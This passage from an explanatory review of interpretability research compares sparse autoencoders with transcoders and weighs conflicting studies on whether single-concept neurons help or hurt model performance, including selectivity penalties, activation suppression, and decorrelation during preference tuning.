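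*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether autoencoders beat random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues cite it to support the view that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using convenient directions that do not match the model's computation.

### A test with known neurons

The Sparse Transformer, the small top-k model trained on children's stories, allows a direct test of this view. The output of each MLP layer is a sum of at most eight neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by a positive activation. An autoencoder decomposes activations into sums of this form, and here the correct vectors are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the output of the middle layer, with 8,192 latents and k = 8 to match the layer's neurons. They also trained a transcoder of the same size, which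 predicts the layer's output from its input.

For each neuron, they found the latent whose direction was most similar to the neuron's output vector, then averaged the similarities. The average was 0.465 for the autoencoder's decoder and 0.709 for the transcoder, which correspond to angles of about 62 and 45 degrees. The transcoder also had a lower normalised squared error (0.010 compared with 0.038). Other settings gave the same ranking.

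| Sparsity setting | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| Top-k, k = 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

As a baseline for these averages, the closest of 8,192 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.24 to any given vector. If every neuron's closest match is at least that similar, the autoencoder's average of 0.465 means that it recovered at most about 30 per cent of neurons exactly. The limit for the transcoder is about 60 per cent. The real percentages are probably lower, since many matches will be partial.

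This is a poor result for the autoencoder, because the correct answer was available to it and its reconstructions were good. Minimizing squared error is evidently not enough to identify the right directions, even with the correct number of latents and the correct k. Matryoshka training did worst, but it was designed for features that form a hierarchy, and these neurons need not form one.

The transcoder's advantage is harder to generalise. It receives the input that determines which neurons activate, and it has almost the same form as the layer it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues reply that it also did better with other values of k and other selection rules, where the match is no longer exact. But all of these versions still compute a few sparse units from the layer's input, as the layer does. An ordinary dense MLP layer does not, so a transcoder may have less of an advantage there. The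 neurons are also a better test of whether a method recovers a computation than of whether it recovers concepts, since the evidence that each represents only one concept is incomplete.

### When recovery is possible in theory

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an autoencoder can recover the true features at all. In their model, the true feature strengths *x* are independent and non-negative, and a matrix $W_p$ compresses them into fewer dimensions, $x_p = W_p x$. The autoencoder sees only $x_p$. It has no biases and no L1 penalty, and it uses the same weights to encode and decode. For certain regular arrangements of the feature directions, they prove that using $W_p^\top$ as the encoder minimises the reconstruction loss, so the latents are

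$$x_m = \text{ReLU}(W_p^\top W_p\, x)$$

Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third largely cancel, so the compressed vector is (0.5, 0.2). The latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third disappears. This shrinkage differs from the kind an L1 penalty causes, because this example has no penalty.

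Part of this problem comes from the compression rather than the autoencoder. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same compressed vector, so no method given only that vector could tell the two cases apart. This ambiguity goes away if the second and third features never occur together. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact, and the solution unique, as features become so rare that an input almost never contains more than one. For more common features, they propose giving less weight in the reconstruction loss to dimensions that mix more features, and report that this makes latents more monosemantic.

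Extreme rarity is a hard condition for a language model to meet, because its activations on a single token probably reflect many features at once. The theorem also assumes that features occur independently, which rules out hierarchies such as "short" and "starts with S". In the toy experiment on absorption, the features were at right angles to each other and nothing was lost to compression, yet the autoencoder still failed to recover a feature once another depended on it. Rarity is therefore not enough for reliable recovery if some features never occur without others.

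## Do single-concept units help or harm a model's performance?

Single-concept units are easier for people to understand, but it isn't obvious why they would improve a network's performance. Some sparse language models, such as the top-k models, predict text less well than dense ones, while others, such as the SoLU models, roughly match them. Those comparisons measure the effect of a training constraint, which doesn't establish whether the resulting units are useful. Two groups have studied whether the units help and reached opposite conclusions. One holds that networks improve as their neurons become less monosemantic, so training should discourage monosemantic neurons. The other finds that models improve when training keeps their activations distinct, and argues for encouraging monosemanticity. An older experiment on image networks seems to support the first group.

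### Turning class selectivity up and down

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, built the class-selectivity index into training. With $\mu_{max}$ for a unit's mean activation on its strongest class and $\mu_{-max}$ for its mean over the rest, the index and the new loss are:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

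Here ε is a tiny constant, and $\overline{SI}$ is the index averaged over the units of each layer and then over layers. A positive α rewards class selectivity and a negative α discourages it. Leavitt and Morcos trained three common image networks, one on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, and two on CIFAR-10. They used 20 random starts for every setting.

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
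|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 5 | Down 0.5 points |

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent at α = 5.

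A network trained with a penalty on selectivity could rotate its activations so that mixtures of units carry the class information instead. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the perpendicular directions with the highest possible selectivity. On average across layers, that maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved the selectivity into mixtures of units.

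They also tested two other explanations for the harm from raising selectivity. Many ResNet20 units died, but preventing this with a version of ReLU that has a small slope below zero did not restore accuracy. Sparse activation was not the cause either, because at α = 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points, most of its units still responded to more than 80 per cent of images. The experiment therefore does not show what an L1 penalty or top-k selection would do, since its units became more selective while remaining active on most inputs.

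It also does not test single-concept units, because the index gives low scores to units that detect features shared by many classes. Rewarding class selectivity would push a unit such as an edge detector away from its concept. This may be why raising class selectivity in only the first three layers hurt accuracy at once. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), in which selectivity for edge orientation was associated with better generalisation, and removing the most orientation-selective units did more damage than removing others. Units for some single concepts may therefore help image networks, even though units for single classes may harm them.

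### Suppressing rare, large activations

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, observe that larger language models seem to rely less on monosemantic neurons. They compare a small network to a pupil who memorises answers, and a large one to an adult who can work them out. In Pythia, a family of language models released in many sizes, they switched off a neuron that responds to French. Loss on French text rose a lot in the 70-million-parameter model and much less in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. They infer that losing monosemantic neurons is a key reason larger models perform better.

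A larger model might instead have several French neurons, each as monosemantic as the single one in the small model, so removing one would matter less. Leavitt and Morcos warn that this kind of redundancy can affect any experiment that removes single units, and suggest it as a reason why such experiments on class selectivity have given conflicting results.

To find monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues score each activation *z* by its squared distance from the neuron's mean, divided by the neuron's variance:

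$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

This score needs no list of features, so it is easy to compute, but it measures how rare an activation is. If a neuron outputs 1 on a share *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its score when active is (1 − *p*)/*p*. That is 99 for a neuron active on 1 per cent of inputs and 49 for one active on 2 per cent, whether the 2 per cent contain one concept or two. Averaged over all inputs, the score is practically 1 for every neuron, because of how variance is defined. The score can therefore identify unusual activations, but its average cannot rank neurons.

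Suppressing the chosen activations can cause training to strengthen them. Suppose a neuron's output *z* averages 1 but is 7 for a picture of a cat. We could pass 1 to the next layer instead, which would force later layers to recognise the cat from other neurons. But 1 is too low for a network that relies on this neuron, so the gradient pushes the value up. If we compute the replacement as *z* − 6, with the 6 held fixed, raising it means raising *z*, and the neuron becomes more active. *Reverse deactivation* computes the replacement as −*z* + 8, which also equals 1, but raising it means lowering *z*, so training weakens the neuron's response.

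Wang and colleagues tested this mainly during fine-tuning, further training of a trained model on a particular task, and suppressed only the highest-scoring neuron in each batch. BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.2 points in two image transformers but did not rise in a third. In a rainfall forecasting model, the main error measure fell by less than 0.02 per cent with untuned settings and by about 0.5 per cent with tuned ones.

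Their controls suggest that lower monosemanticity did not produce the small gains. In the largest image transformer, reverse deactivation lowered the score of the chosen activations by an average of 0.013 per cent per update, whereas the *z* − 6 method raised it by 0.044 per cent. Both methods gave an accuracy of 85.1 per cent, the same as the unmodified model. In the middle-sized transformer, both improved accuracy from 83.2 to 83.4 per cent. Hiding a strong activation from later layers may work like dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them.

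### Suppression from the start of training

In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to pretraining, when a model learns from scratch. Reverse deactivation relies on strong activations already being useful, which is rarely true early in training. Their method, L2E, adds a penalty of $\log (z - \bar z)^2$ to roughly the highest-scoring 2 per cent of activations in a layer. The slope of this penalty is $2/(z - \bar z)$, so it pulls less on an activation the further it is from the mean, whereas an L1 penalty pulls equally on all activations.

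They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of the usual number of steps, applying L2E to the two middle layers. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent, without and with L2E, on prompts that contain no worked examples.

| Test (accuracy from guessing) | 70M | 410M | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, hard science questions (25) | 17.1 → 18.8 | 18.5 → 20.3 | 22.5 → 23.0 |
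| PIQA, physical common sense (50) | 58.9 → 59.6 | 63.8 → 64.0 | 67.7 → 68.0 |
| SciQ, science exam questions (25) | 64.3 → 65.1 | 74.0 → 74.7 | 79.1 → 81.5 |
| ARC-Easy, easier science questions (25) | 38.8 → 38.1 | 45.5 → 44.2 | 52.2 → 50.4 |

On the first three tests, which make up the main results, L2E improved accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons, including those with five worked examples in the prompt, and helped more on average than ordinary dropout. Such consistent gains are some evidence that L2E helps, but 11 of the 18 differences are smaller than one percentage point, and each accuracy has a standard error of about one to one and a half points. The comparisons are also far from independent because they involve only three model sizes.

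Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell in five of six comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons work like rote memory, which helps with easy questions and hinders reasoning on hard ones. The accuracies give this theory little support, because every model did worse than guessing on ARC-Challenge. The ARC-Easy results are more informative, because all the models clearly beat guessing there. Results on two broader collections of tasks, MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, were mixed, and the researchers decline to credit L2E with the improvements.

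When used in pretraining, the older method, reverse deactivation, lowered SciQ accuracy from 64.3 to 44.6 per cent in the smallest model and from 79.1 to 76.8 per cent in the largest. Both methods suppress similar activations, but the newer one raised accuracy, so the effect depends heavily on how the suppression works.

It is also doubtful that L2E suppresses monosemantic neurons in particular. It acts on the residual stream at the output of each transformer block, where single coordinates normally have no special meaning. Wang and colleagues also seem to treat each coordinate as a new neuron at every position, since they count 5,242,880 neurons per layer in the largest model, which is the model's width (2,560) times the number of positions in a passage (2,048).

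They checked the score against labelled text. For each neuron, they found which of nine labels gave the highest average score, then counted how often a suppressed activation occurred on text with a different label. With 1 per cent of activations suppressed in the smallest model, this happened in 5.2 per cent of cases when the labels were natural languages, 21.8 per cent when they were sources of text, and 67 per cent when they were programming languages. They attribute the differences partly to the quality of the labelled datasets. Natural languages are also easy to tell apart, because a passage in French differs from one in German in almost every word.

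### The case for encouraging distinct activations

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the claim in the first of these papers that larger models are less monosemantic. They use a measure from earlier work based on neurons' input weights and biases. By this measure, Pythia 410M is more monosemantic than Pythia 6.9B, but Pythia 1B is less monosemantic than Pythia 1.4B. The two larger versions of GPT-2 that they tested also score higher than a smaller one. They conclude that monosemanticity has no clear relationship with size, and add that models of different sizes often differ in other ways.

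The L2E paper later compared six Pythia sizes using its own score and found that monosemanticity declined as size increased. The two measures can disagree because one is based on weights and the other on how far activations deviate. Even a steady decline would show only a correlation between monosemanticity and performance, since larger models differ in other ways, including having more parameters, that could account for their better performance.

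Yan and colleagues then tested the opposite intervention, a decorrelation penalty that pushes the activation vectors for different inputs towards right angles. They added it to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a finished model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. The training data covered three goals: continuing toxic prompts harmlessly, reframing negative thoughts positively, and not telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged the answers. Each cell gives the percentage it accepted for ordinary DPO, an L1 penalty, and the decorrelation penalty.

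| Model | Toxicity | Reframing | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44 / 50 / 56 | 45.6 / 47.8 / 53.3 | 11.1 / 13.3 / 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 30 / 28 / 43 | 69.5 / 62.8 / 75.8 | 68.0 / 67.0 / 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 56 / 58 / 57 | 78.3 / 83.6 / 84.2 | 13.3 / 11.1 / 17.8 |

Decorrelation beat ordinary DPO in all nine cases. It beat the L1 penalty in eight, although Yan and colleagues write that the L1 penalty was worse in every case. The L1 penalty did better than DPO in five cases and worse in four, so encouraging sparse activations had no consistent effect here.

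These gains are much larger than those from suppression, but the tests may be small. The toxicity scores are all whole numbers, which would fit a test of 100 prompts. At that size, gaps of 12 or 13 points would be just under two standard errors. The toxicity judge also rejected refusals, so part of the toxicity gain could come from models refusing less often. Performance also depended strongly on which layer received the penalty. A middle layer worked best for toxicity, and a very early one worked best for reframing.

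Yan and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting. With few examples, DPO keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, and the model can do this by exploiting superficial cues. Decorrelation may force the model to use more varied information. This explanation is plausible, especially as two of the datasets were small, but it would hold equally well if every neuron responded to several concepts.

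### Three different quantities

None of the measures that these experiments changed counts the concepts a unit responds to. Suppose there are 200 equally common image classes and a unit is either on or off. The table shows the unit's class selectivity and its deviation score φ when it is on.

| What turns the unit on | Concepts | Class selectivity | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 1.00 | 199 |
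| Two unrelated classes | 2 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Fur, found in 40 classes | 1 | 0.67 | 4 |

The unit with two unrelated concepts scores far higher than the fur detector on both measures of monosemanticity. Training to lower either score would penalize the mixed unit more than the fur detector, while training to raise it could replace the fur detector with a mixed unit.

The decorrelation measure has a different flaw. It depends only on the angles between activation vectors, which rotation leaves unchanged, so it cannot show whether concepts line up with units. Yan and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns overlap between weight vectors, which is closer to superposition but has the same flaw. They also treat higher variance across a vector's entries as a sign of sparser activations, but doubling every entry would quadruple the variance without setting any entry to zero.

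The two groups therefore don't contradict each other. A model could have fewer extreme activations and also more distinct vectors for different inputs, and both changes might help. The best-supported finding is narrow and concerns image classifiers, which can do without much of their class selectivity and lose accuracy when training adds more. Decorrelation probably helps preference tuning on small datasets, though the reasons may not involve single neurons. The evidence that suppressing rare activations improves language models is weaker, because the gains are small and results worsened on the most informative of the four tests in the table.

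The toy models of Jermyn and colleagues come closer to a direct test. In these models, the method that favoured monosemantic neurons lowered the loss only when the network had more neurons than features. If the same holds in larger networks, whether single-concept units help or harm a model could depend on how many units it has for the features it needs.
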